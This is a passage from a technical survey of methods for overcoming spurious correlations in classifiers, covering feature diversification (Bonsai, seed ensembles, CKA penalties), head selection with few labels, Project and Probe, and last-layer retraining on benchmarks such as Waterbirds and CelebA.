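With both penalties, as few as four models covered all four image types, and eight models reached 62.1% on the photographs. The researchers then dropped the penalties and fine-tuned each model on only the pixels it responded to most strongly, which raised the score on the photographs to 67.4%. In the same experiments, eight models trained with the 2021 penalty alone scored 53.5% on house numbers, far below the 82.1% in the original paper, so results for small collections seem to depend heavily on the set-up. Teney and colleagues learned the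 manifold from both training and test collages, which together contain every combination of images, so this version does use unlabelled target data.

On Camelyon17, they trained 12 linear classifiers on the frozen representation of an ERM network. A linear classifier's input gradient is its weight vector. The best classifier reached 81.6% accuracy on the new hospital, or 82.5% after fine-tuning and merging, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training on the same representation. They chose it using test labels, and accuracy on the training hospitals did not show which classifier was best on the new one. However, accuracy on 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 99.87% with accuracy on the full test set.

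The final accuracy depended strongly on the choice of pre-trained network. The shared encoder can't be trained together with the classifiers, because it could copy one feature into several entries of its output and give each classifier its own copy. The gradients would then be perpendicular even though the classifiers used the same cue.

### Why one training run discards features

The gradient penalties cannot recover a cue that the frozen encoder has discarded. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, explain why ordinary training tends to discard cues. Let $C_S^*(\Phi)$ be the lowest expected loss that a linear classifier can reach on the source distribution using the representation $\Phi$. Suppose that two networks have representations $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ that both reach the lowest loss possible. Joining them can't raise the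 loss, because the classifier can ignore the additional entries, and can't lower it, because it is already at the minimum. Therefore

$$C_S^*(\Phi_1) = C_S^*(\Phi_1\cup\Phi_2) = C_S^*(\Phi_2)$$

Each representation makes the other redundant on the source distribution, even if one records only grass and the other only body shape. But on photographs of cows on beaches, the joined representation can be far better than the grass representation alone.

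Redundancy also affects features within one network. As with gradient starvation, once the grass entries have lowered the loss, creating or keeping an entry for body shape does little to lower it further. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, tends to remove such an entry. Zhang and Bottou trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when they trained linear probes on these networks for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, weight decay lowered the probes' accuracy from 49.7% to 29.2%. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10, the difference was only three points.

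They also saved five snapshots of a single network during training with large steps. The joined snapshots recognised new classes from a few examples about as well as five separately trained networks, and substantially better than the best single snapshot. The network had evidently learned useful features during training and later lost them.

### Joining networks trained from different seeds

The simplest remedy is to train several networks that differ only in their random seed, join their representations, and fit one linear probe to them. Zhang and Bottou did this with ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and compared the combination with wider versions of the same network. The last two columns give the accuracy of probes on new tasks, including iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs.

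| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained together as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

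The four separate networks are almost eight points better than the wide network on iNaturalist with a quarter of the parameters, although they do about equally well on ImageNet and their representations have the same number of entries. The four networks trained together have the same architecture as the four separate ones but do worse on every task. Zhang and Bottou found that one of the jointly trained networks could classify ImageNet with 74.3% accuracy on its own, while the other three reached only 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%. These three had little left to learn once the first had reduced the loss.

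Fine-tuning the ten joined networks as a unit lost much of their advantage, reaching 64.4% accuracy on iNaturalist. Fine-tuning each network separately, then joining them and training a classifier, reached 69.1%.

These gains are compatible with the finding that a new seed rarely changes which cue a network uses, because networks that rely on the same main cues can still retain different minor features, and a probe for a new task can use those. Recognising new species is also a different problem from coping with a shortcut. The 32 ordinary networks trained on the collages all based their predictions on the digits, and Teney and colleagues didn't test whether a probe on the networks' joined representations could have used the photographs instead.

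### Searching for the missing features

Training with different random seeds leaves the choice of additional features to chance. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) look for these features deliberately with an algorithm they call Bonsai. It trains an ordinary model and divides the source examples into those the model classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. It then trains a second model from scratch to minimise the loss of whichever group has the higher average loss. Later rounds add more groups. Finally, a new network with one head per model learns to reproduce all the models' predictions, so its representation must support all of them.

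Colored MNIST shows why this works. If the first model predicts from colour alone, colour predicts the label correctly for every image in one group and incorrectly for every image in the other. The digit predicts the label correctly for 75% of the images in both groups, because digit and colour are independent given the label. A model that minimises the loss of the worse group should therefore use the digit.

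A representation that contains both cues doesn't determine which one the classifier should use. On a frozen Bonsai representation, ERM scored 35.6% in the Colored MNIST test environment, while IRM, which had environment labels, scored 69.9%. Zhang and colleagues had access to the test results when they chose the settings.

On Camelyon17, an ordinary classifier did benefit, scoring 78.2% on a frozen representation from two rounds, compared with 66.6% for ERM. The two models that went into the representation scored 66.6% and 73.2% on their own, so the benefit came from combining their features. A third round found weaker features and reduced the score to 72.9%.

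Zhang and Bottou later compared Bonsai with random seeds on the same task. Two joined networks scored 74.3% and twenty scored 76.5%. They conclude that deliberate diversification remains better, but Bonsai's 1.7-point lead over twenty seeds is smaller than the 2.6-point standard deviation of its own results. Its need for only two discovery rounds is a stronger argument for Bonsai.

Bonsai, like JTT, depends on the model making mistakes. If every cow in the source data stands on grass, the first model classifies everything correctly and the search for new features ends. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a solution because the features are perfectly predictive in every training environment, but the model may still be detecting grass rather than cows.

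*Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (Zhang and Bottou, 2024) proposes a method that avoids repeated training. Dropout sets randomly chosen entries of the representation to zero at each training step, so the classifier has to work with the remaining entries. Suppose ten entries record grass and one records body shape. If dropout removes half of the entries, the body entry remains without any of the grass entries in only 0.05% of cases. If it removes 90%, this happens in 3.5% of cases, which pushes the classifier much more strongly to use body shape. According to the paper, training a large network from scratch with so much dropout is practically impossible, but fine-tuning a pre-trained network on a fairly small data set is feasible. Like the gradient penalties on photographs, this method starts from features already learned in someone else's training run.

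### Removing dominant directions

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, looks for a way to find hidden cues with neither target data nor a pre-trained encoder. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, which one can write as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

The vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in the layer's input, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the layer responds along each one. Yunis assumes that the directions with the largest singular values carry the most important features. After training a network, Yunis collects the top three input directions of each layer except the last in a matrix $V$. The next network starts from scratch, and each training step leaves those directions out:

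$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I - VV^\top)$$

The same projection applies to the weights, so the new layer can't respond to anything along the removed directions. Each round adds three directions to $V$. For a linear classifier with one output, the only such direction is the weight vector, so the next classifier's gradient would have to be perpendicular to it, as in Ross and colleagues' method.

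Yunis tested this on MNIST-CIFAR with small fully connected networks. In the first round, the top two directions of the first layer were recognisable as digit detectors. Swapping the zeros and ones in the test images made the network wrong almost every time, while swapping the automobiles and trucks had no effect. After many rounds, swapping the automobiles and trucks led to error rates above 70%, so the later networks relied heavily on the photographs. No training image had conflicting cues, so this is one of the few successes on a complete correlation using only source data.

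The later networks also made more mistakes on ordinary test images, because photographs are harder to classify than digits. The digits always appear in the same half of the image, so removing them with a limited number of directions is probably easier than removing grass from natural photographs. When Yunis treated each gradient as one long vector instead of a matrix, the networks kept using the digits. Two very long vectors can easily be perpendicular without the networks differing in any important way.

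### Penalising similar representations

The projection method did not carry over to larger networks. Yunis trained collections of ten ResNet-18s on ten ImageNet classes and fitted linear probes for CIFAR-100.

| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Random seeds | 29.8% |
| Projection | 30.4% |
| CKA penalty | 35.7% |

Networks trained from different random seeds again outperformed a wider network, but adding projection barely helped. Hidden units have no fixed order, so a new network can avoid the forbidden directions by learning a familiar feature in different units. Similarity measurements support this explanation, since the projected networks resembled one another about as much as networks trained from different random seeds did.

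Yunis therefore penalised similarity directly, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ contain two networks' representations of the same batch, with one row per image and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. The standard linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. (The thesis prints the formula with the transposes reversed, but describes the standard measure.) CKA compares which images each network represents as similar to one another, so reordering the hidden units doesn't change it. Yunis trained the first network normally. Each later one received a penalty for its similarity to a randomly chosen earlier network, averaged over several middle layers.

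The CKA penalty raised accuracy by almost six points over random seeds, the clearest gain for explicit diversity in these transfer experiments. Tuning may account for some of the gain, because Yunis reports the best result from several penalty strengths and choices of layer, and random seeds have no such settings to tune. Using only ten classes may also enlarge the gain, since a network can distinguish ten classes while ignoring most of the image content.

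This result doesn't show that CKA can separate a shortcut from a core cue. Suppose one network records only grass and another only body shape. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, the CKA between their representations is zero. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the representations are identical, so their CKA is 1, as high as for two grass detectors. Real representations contain more than one binary cue, but the penalty still discourages cues that agree with the label. Conditioning on the label removed this problem in Pace and colleagues' objective. Yunis did not test the CKA penalty on MNIST-CIFAR.

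### Language models

Yunis then trained small language models on BabiStories, a collection of stories in simple language, and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Averaging the predictions of six models trained from different seeds worked better than using one model three times as wide on the Wikipedia text, but slightly worse on the stories. The thesis doesn't list the larger model's loss, so the size of the advantage on Wikipedia is unclear.

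None of the explicit methods clearly improved on the random seeds. The table gives the loss on Wikipedia for the best version of each (lower is better).

| Ensemble of six models | Loss |
|---|---|
| Random seeds | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| CKA penalty | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| Reward for differing from the ensemble's prediction | 7.66 ± 0.02 |
| More weight on tokens that earlier models got wrong | 7.65 ± 0.02 |
| More weight on tokens about which earlier models were uncertain | 7.65 ± 0.02 |

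The largest improvement is 0.03, from the best of many settings. For the method in the last row, a second evaluation of the same runs gave 7.68, which suggests differences this small are noise. All the ensembles also did poorly in absolute terms. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, 7.68 is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 2,200 tokens. Models that were better at the target text might respond differently to a diversity loss.

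The CKA penalty made the language models' representations less similar. But the gradients of the prediction loss with respect to those representations stayed about as similar as before, whereas in the image experiments the gradients had also become less similar. Yunis concludes that the language models satisfied the penalty without changing what they predicted, much as two grass detectors can satisfy a gradient penalty by using different dead pixels.

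Rewarding different predictions avoids that problem, but the loss then rewards a model for differing from its predecessors whether it has found another valid pattern or is wrong. Many of the tokens that earlier models got wrong may be unpredictable.

An explicit diversity loss therefore seems most useful when one easy cue is enough to achieve a low training loss, as with the digits in the collages, because models trained from new seeds then learn the same cue. Predicting the next word of a story already requires many different features, so a penalty may add little useful difference between separate runs. However, Yunis's stories contained no designed shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show whether a diversity loss would help a language model that relies on one.

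## Adapting to the new distribution with few labels

Once training has produced a grass detector and a cow detector, someone still has to test which one works on the new photographs. Diverse training is attractive partly because this step should be fast.

### What "fast" can mean

Fast adaptation can mean using few target labels, few training steps or few new parameters. These usually go together, but choosing the best of several already trained heads requires labels even though it trains no parameters. Some other methods use no labels but take many training steps.

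Studies measure adaptation differently. Pace and colleagues kept the label budget fixed and varied the number of new parameters. Lee and colleagues varied the number of labels from 4 to 128. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, varied both labels and parameters. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, updated their models after every new example, so their learning curves reflect both the number of examples and the number of training steps. Shamsi used no target labels and reported running time.

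### From selecting a head to retraining the network

Methods for using target labels differ in how much of the model they fit, so they also differ in what they can recover if no head relies on the core cue.

| Option | What it fits | If no head relies on the core cue |
|---|---|---|
| Select one head | Nothing | Fails, however many labels there are |
| Weight the heads' outputs | One weight per head | Can work if the heads use the cue to different degrees |
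| Train a linear probe | One weight per entry of the representation, 2,048 for ResNet-50 | Can work if the representation contains the cue |
| Retrain more of the network | Up to 23.5 million weights for ResNet-50 | Can work given enough labels |

Weighting the heads can work even when selecting either one fails. Let $g$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, let $b$ be $+1$ for a cow's body and $-1$ for a camel's, and suppose that the two heads compute $f_1 = 3g + b$ and $f_2 = 2g + b$. Both misclassify the cow on the beach as a camel, but $3f_2 - 2f_1 = b$, which separates cows from camels perfectly. However, if the two outputs contain independent errors of equal size, the error in this combination is 3.6 times as large. If neither head responds to the body, no weights can help.

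A linear probe doesn't depend on the heads, but it often has more weights than labels, in which case many probes fit the labels perfectly. Retraining the whole network makes this problem worse. Chen and colleagues warn that conventional fine-tuning may overfit a small target set and distort what the network learned earlier.

All four options need labelled photographs in which the cues conflict. Both detectors classify a cow on grass correctly, so even a thousand such labelled photographs would not help to choose between them.

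### How many labels head selection needs

Suppose that a grass head and a cow head disagree on half of the target photographs, and that the cow head is right on 90% of those. For a randomly chosen photograph, let $Z$ be $+1$ if only the cow head is right, $-1$ if only the grass head is right, and 0 if they agree. These values have probabilities of 45%, 5% and 50%, so the mean of $Z$ is $\mu = 0.4$. After labelling $m$ photographs, one picks the head with more correct answers, which is the cow head whenever the average $\bar Z$ is positive. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to stray from its mean. Here it gives

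$$P(\bar{Z} \le 0) \le e^{-m\mu^2/2}$$

The right-hand side falls below 5% once $m$ exceeds $2\ln 20/0.4^2 \approx 37.4$, so 38 random labels are enough for 95% confidence. Labeling only randomly chosen photographs on which the heads disagree raises $\mu$ to 0.8, so 10 labels are enough.

Lee and colleagues prove a more general bound for DivDis. To find the best of $N$ heads with a failure probability of at most $\delta$, it is enough to label

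$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random photographs, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. Their proof requires the measured error of every head to be within $\Delta/2$ of its true error, which is stricter than comparing two heads directly. For the example, one can also calculate the exact probability of choosing correctly, with a coin toss to settle ties.

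| Labels needed for 95% confidence | Random photographs | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 7 | 3 |
| Hoeffding's inequality for two heads | 38 | 10 |
| Lee and colleagues' bound | 55 | 14 |

The number of heads has little effect on the bound, which rises from 55 to 99 labels with 64 heads and the same $\Delta$. The difference $\Delta$ between the best two heads matters much more, since halving it quadruples the number of labels, although choosing the wrong one does little harm when the two are almost equally good. The bound only concerns finding the best available head, which may still be bad, as with the two ordinarily trained networks on the completely correlated Waterbirds dataset.

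### Choosing what to label

DivDis normally chooses which images to label by active querying. For each unlabelled target image, it adds up the differences between the heads' predictions. It then requests labels for the images with the largest totals and keeps the head with the highest accuracy on them. On MNIST-CIFAR, one label chosen this way was enough to find the better head, while random selection needed about 32.

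Random selection lets people label the images before the heads are trained. It is also safer because the bounds above assume random draws, and the images with the strongest disagreement may be unusual. They might be blurred or mislabelled, or nearly all of them might be cows on sand, which would make a head that leans towards "cow" look better than it is.

A third strategy needs no target labels. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, to source images from MNIST-CIFAR. Both heads gave the same answer, but one responded to the digit and the other to the photograph, so a person who knows that the photograph is what matters can pick the right head. They suggest automating this by comparing the heat maps with existing annotations of where the objects are. The strategy should work best when the cues occupy different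 parts of the image, since a heat map would probably not separate an animal's colour from its shape.

### Four labels against 128

Lee and colleagues measured label efficiency on the completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. They compared DivDis with two methods that learn directly from the target labels. The first added the labelled images, which all came from groups missing in the source data, to the training set and trained with ERM. The second trained an ERM network on the source data, then refitted its last layer on a small set with the same number of images from each group.

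DivDis had higher worst-group accuracy with 4 labels than refitting the last layer or retraining with ERM had with 128. Refitting needed far fewer labels than retraining, but DivDis did much better than both even when it chose its labels at random. This is consistent with the example above, where four random labels are enough to pick the right head about 90% of the time. ERM's poor performance is also unsurprising, since 128 extra images make up only 2.7% of the Waterbirds training set, and a network can memorise that many exceptions while still relying on the background.

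The comparison isn't even, though, because only DivDis had already trained on unlabelled target images in which the cues conflict. The alternatives, however, received more informative labels, because someone had to know each bird's background to select images from the right groups. The experiment therefore supports the fairly specific claim that a suitable unlabelled set can replace most of the labels.

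### Project and Probe

Head selection works only if one of the heads is right. Chen and colleagues argue that adapting to a new distribution may require something between the heads, so they learn a few directions that a small probe can combine.

The method starts from a frozen, pre-trained network that turns each image into a vector of, for example, 1,024 entries. The "project" step uses only source data. It finds the direction $\Pi_1$ that best predicts the source labels, then the best direction $\Pi_2$ perpendicular to $\Pi_1$, and continues until it has $d$ directions. The "probe" step describes each labelled target image by its $d$ coordinates along these directions and fits a linear classifier to them.

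Suppose that one entry of the vector records grass and another body shape. Both are $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels in the source data, plus random noise, and the noise in the shape entry has nine times the variance. Under the usual Gaussian assumptions, the best source direction weights each entry by the inverse of its noise variance, so $\Pi_1$ is proportional to $(9, 1)$ and mostly detects grass. The perpendicular direction is $(-1, 9)$, which still predicts the source labels well, as in the example of perpendicular gradients. A probe on the target can then combine them:

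$$1\cdot(9,1) + 9\cdot(-1,9) = (0, 82)$$

This is a pure shape detector, and finding it took two weights instead of 1,024.

The example depends on the two entries having unequal noise. If they were equally noisy, $\Pi_1$ would be proportional to $(1,1)$, and the perpendicular direction $(-1,1)$ would give zero for both a typical cow on grass and a typical camel on sand. Nothing in the source data would favor it over the other 1,022 directions. Perpendicular directions separate cues less reliably than the method's motivation suggests.

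### The bias-variance argument

Using fewer directions makes the probe easier to fit but may exclude the classifier that one needs. Chen and colleagues express this as a bound on how much worse the fitted probe is than the best linear classifier on the full vector. With $M$ target labels, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference is at most a constant times

$$\|(I-\mathbf{\Pi}_d)\,w_T^*\|_2 + \frac{\sqrt{d} + B\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{M}}$$

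Here $w_T^*$ is the best classifier for the target, $\mathbf{\Pi}_d$ projects it onto the $d$ chosen directions, and $B$ is an upper limit on the loss.

The first term, the bias, is the length of the part of $w_T^*$ that the chosen directions miss. In the example with unequal noise, $w_T^* = (0,1)$, and the missing part has length 0.99 with $\Pi_1$ alone and zero with both directions. If there were no shift, $\Pi_1$ alone would be enough. Choosing 64 random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space would still miss about 97% of the length.

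The second term, the variance, depends on the number of directions and labels but not on the shift. Its main part grows with $\sqrt{d/M}$, so keeping it as small with all 1,024 directions as with two would require 512 times as many labels. The bound leaves out constants, so it shows how the two terms scale but doesn't predict a particular accuracy.

In simulations with 20-dimensional Gaussian data, using a single direction worked best when there was no shift, regardless of the number of labels. Under the most severe shift, using all 20 directions worked best.

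### What Project and Probe gained

Chen and colleagues tested the method on six image data sets with different amounts of target data. The table compares it with an ordinary linear probe on two of these data sets. Living17 contains 17 kinds of animal, with different subgroups in training and testing, and FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of site. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Labels per class | Living17: ordinary probe | Living17: Project and Probe | FMoW: ordinary probe | FMoW: Project and Probe |
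|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1% | 91.2% | 17.5% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 95.7% | 24.0% | 28.7% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 35.1% | 37.2% |

These gains of 0.4 to 4.7 points are smaller than the 5–15% overall improvement that Chen and colleagues report. With five labels per class on Living17, a random projection also reached 99.2%.

The experiments on Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17 and the four-image collages used between 2 and 128 labels per class. Project and Probe was the best method or tied for best throughout, and its lead over the ordinary probe was largest with few labels. On three of the four data sets, it also beat Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty on average. The gradient penalty did well under mild shifts but fell behind under severe ones, even with many labels.

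Tuning probably contributed to this record. Chen and colleagues chose the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the number of directions with a labelled target validation set, so they used more labels than the stated two per class. One of the six settings for the number of directions was 1,024. When the feature vector has 1,024 dimensions, using that many directions is the ordinary probe in rotated coordinates, so a method with this option should rarely do much worse than the ordinary probe.

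The best number of directions also varied with the shift. One direction was best when the spurious cue still matched the label on the target. On the "Minority" targets, where the correlation fails, the probe needed more directions and more labels. The saving in labels is therefore smallest for the shifts that diverse training is meant to address. Chen and colleagues leave open how to choose the number of directions, or any other setting, without target labels.

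The method takes little computing time. The networks' outputs had to be stored only once, and nearly 30,000 runs then finished within 24 hours on four ordinary processors.

### When the spurious cue is useful again

If the "Minority" targets contain only birds on the wrong background, as the name suggests, a classifier could also succeed there by predicting the type of bird usually found on the other background. High accuracy after adaptation therefore wouldn't prove that the probe uses the bird. But using the background is fine if the aim is accuracy on this particular target.

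Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, build a method around this possibility. They write the predictor for a new domain $e$ as

$$f^e(x) = g(x) + M^e h(x)$$

where $g$ is a fixed predictor based on stable cues, $h$ represents the unstable ones, and $M^e$ is a small linear correction fitted to a few examples from the new domain.

Colored MNIST has exactly this form, because the log-odds from digit and colour add. The digit always contributes $\pm 1.10$. The weight on colour is $+2.20$ in the first training environment, $+1.39$ in the second and $-2.20$ in the test environment, where colour matches the label only 10% of the time. Changing only the colour weight to its test value gives 90% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 75% from the digit alone. Ten labelled test images would almost always be enough to reveal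 the change of sign, since colour matches the label in fewer than five of them with probability 99.8%.

To learn $g$ and $h$, Jiang and Veitch use several training domains and a penalty based on the same conditional independence that Pace and colleagues use. They prove that the stable and unstable parts are independent given the label if the label influences the image and a hidden common cause links the label to the unstable part. In practice, they enforce the weaker condition that $g$ and $h$ are uncorrelated given the label, because it is easier to compute. Neither condition guarantees the right split, so they also need training domains that differ in how the unstable cues behave.

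### Adaptation speed as evidence about causes

Fast adaptation is the goal in all of the work above, but Bengio and colleagues use it as a measurement to find out which of two variables causes the other.

Their example is rain and umbrellas. Suppose that it rains on 20% of days, and that people open umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. One model stores how often it rains and how likely umbrellas are in each kind of weather. Another stores how often umbrellas are open and how likely rain is in each case. Both can fit the data perfectly, so test data from the same climate can't distinguish them. If the climate changes so that it rains on half of all days, the first model has to change one number, from 20% to 50%, while the second has to change all three. The share of days with umbrellas rises from 26% to 50%, the probability of rain given an umbrella from 69% to 90%, and the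 probability of rain without one from 3% to 10%.

When each variable takes $N$ values, a change in the cause requires the model with the correct causal direction to re-estimate $N-1$ parameters, and the model with the reverse direction to re-estimate $N^2-1$. For $N=10$, that is 9 parameters versus 99. Bengio and colleagues simulated 10,000 such changes and found that the correct model adapted faster. Its advantage was greatest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough data both models performed equally well.

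They then used this lead as a training signal. The learner assigns a probability to each direction being correct. In each episode, both models adapt to a few examples from a changed distribution, and the learner raises the probability of the direction whose model predicted those examples better while adapting. The probabilities converged on the correct direction within 500 episodes.

This is a different sense of fast adaptation from the one in Pace and colleagues' title. Each episode needs few examples, but the learner must go through many distribution shifts, whereas a classifier moved to a new hospital faces only one. The advantage also depends on what changes. If people's umbrella habits changed and the weather did not, the general count for $N=10$ would be 90 parameters against 99. Bengio and colleagues mostly gave their models the causal variables. When they hid the variables, they used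 a rotation, and the network had to learn a single angle to recover them. Recovering "cow" and "grass" from pixels is far harder. They describe their work as only a first step.

### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on the unlabelled target images as they arrive. A common approach, used by Tent, changes only the parameters of the normalisation layers to lower the entropy of the predictions, which makes them more confident. Shamsi points out that entropy measures confidence, not correctness. In a problem with two classes, a prediction of 95% "cow" has the same entropy as one of 95% "camel".

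This limitation is serious when a classifier relies on a spurious correlation. The linear classifier from the discussion of gradient starvation outputs $-4$ for the cow on the beach, which corresponds to a 98% probability of "camel". The entropy is already low, and lowering it further makes the classifier more certain of the wrong answer.

Shamsi also shows that the result can depend on chance. Five runs of a stronger method, DeYO, on blurred ImageNet pictures ended with almost the same entropy, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

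The proposed remedy adapts three copies of the normalisation parameters at once, with different optimiser settings, and averages their predictions. The most successful version penalises similarity between the copies' input gradients, as in Teney and colleagues' method. The printed formula has the opposite sign from the description. The table shows average accuracy on the target data over five runs.

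| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 56.3% | 81.9% |
| DeYO | 76.9% | 86.5% |
| Three copies, no diversity penalty | 79.2% | 87.9% |
| Three copies, gradient penalty | 81.3% | 89.2% |

Three copies with the penalty beat DeYO by 4.5 points on Colored MNIST and 2.7 on Waterbirds. About half of each gain comes from having several copies and the rest from the penalty. The results don't include standard deviations or worst-group accuracies for these two data sets, or any figures for the model before adaptation, so it is unclear how much of the original problem the method solves. An accuracy of 81.3% is higher than a model can reach from the digit alone in Colored MNIST with the usual label noise, so the figure isn't comparable with those for Pace and colleagues' networks.

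The largest difference in the table, 20.6 points on Colored MNIST, is between Tent and DeYO. DeYO cuts each image into patches, shuffles them, and learns only from images whose predictions become much less confident after shuffling. Shuffling destroys a digit's shape but leaves its colour intact, so this filter favours images that the model classifies by shape. The filter, which Shamsi's method also uses, probably accounts for most of the improvement over Tent. It assumes that shape is the core cue, information that a few target labels would otherwise have to supply.

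The three copies also take longer to run. Processing 50,000 images took 351 seconds, compared with 134 for DeYO and 79 without any adaptation.

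## Whether ordinary training already learns the features needed

The few target labels that can select a head from a diverse collection can also fit a linear probe on an ordinary ERM network. If that network already detects cows and merely gives this information too little weight, a new last layer would solve the problem in minutes. There would be little reason to train several predictors, collect photographs in which the cues conflict, or tune a diversity loss. This objection to diversity training depends on three claims:

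- A linear classifier can read the core cue from ERM's representation.
- Developers have a small labelled set, balanced so that the spurious cue doesn't predict the label.
- Retraining the last layer on that set removes the reliance on the spurious cue.

Testing these claims requires distinguishing whether a cue is present, readable or used. A cue is present if some layer of the network carries information about it, and the input pixels always do. It is readable if a linear classifier can recover it from the representation with the labels available. It is used if the network's predictions depend on it. A head that gives grass a weight of 3 and body shape a weight of 1 misclassifies the cow on the beach even though body shape is perfectly readable. According to the objection, ordinary training usually has this result, where the cue is readable but the head gives it too little weight.

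### Deep feature reweighting

The best-known evidence comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has five steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on the source data, without group labels.
2. Discard the head, freeze the rest, and compute the representations of a separate validation set.
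3. Build a balanced set by keeping every example from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the balanced set, with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values.
5. Repeat this with ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which matters because the balanced set for Waterbirds has only about 500 images, while the representation has 2,048 entries. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 92.9% to 87.7%. On CelebA, the smallest group, blond men, makes up about 1% of the data, so a balanced set of four equal groups can use only about 4% of the images.

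The next table gives worst-group accuracies. In CivilComments, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Data set | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO but needs group labels only for the validation set.

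Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the ERM networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds images scored 73.8% in the worst group on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the first network had learned to recognise birds almost as well. The first network's output for a whole image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. A new head can correct errors caused by the background by changing how much each part contributes to the sum.

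### Better weights or better features

If ERM's features are good enough, the gains from methods designed for robustness should come from the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After DFR, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO. Across six data sets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a new last layer.

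The choice of network made a larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA and found that networks with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after DFR. The best, from the ConvNeXt family of convolutional networks, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. The pattern held for satellite images but not for chest X-rays, where DFR often failed to improve on the original head.

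None of these training methods rewards diversity, so the comparison doesn't rule out that diversity training learns better features. Izmailov and colleagues leave open whether any method can substantially improve on ERM's representation for a given network, and suggest testing methods that increase feature diversity. One candidate is Zhang and colleagues' Bonsai. On Camelyon17, an ordinary classifier trained on Bonsai's frozen representation did better than ERM.

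### What pre-training contributes

Most of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on Waterbirds or CelebA. ImageNet contains many birds in many settings, so the networks' ability to recognise birds may come from pretraining rather than from ERM on the biased data. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two sources by leaving out one stage of training at a time.

| Training of the network | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: DFR | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: DFR |
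|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased data | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The biased data only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, a network never trained on the data set comes within about four points of the full DFR procedure. Without ImageNet pre-training, DFR reaches only 53.9%, plausibly because 4,800 training images are too few to learn what birds look like. On CelebA, pre-training adds only three points, and most of the useful features come from the biased data. CelebA is therefore better evidence that ERM itself learns the core cue.

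Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning. A large ConvNeXt scored 94.0% before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. Its pre-training data, a larger version of ImageNet, include many of the Waterbirds species as classes.

### New domains

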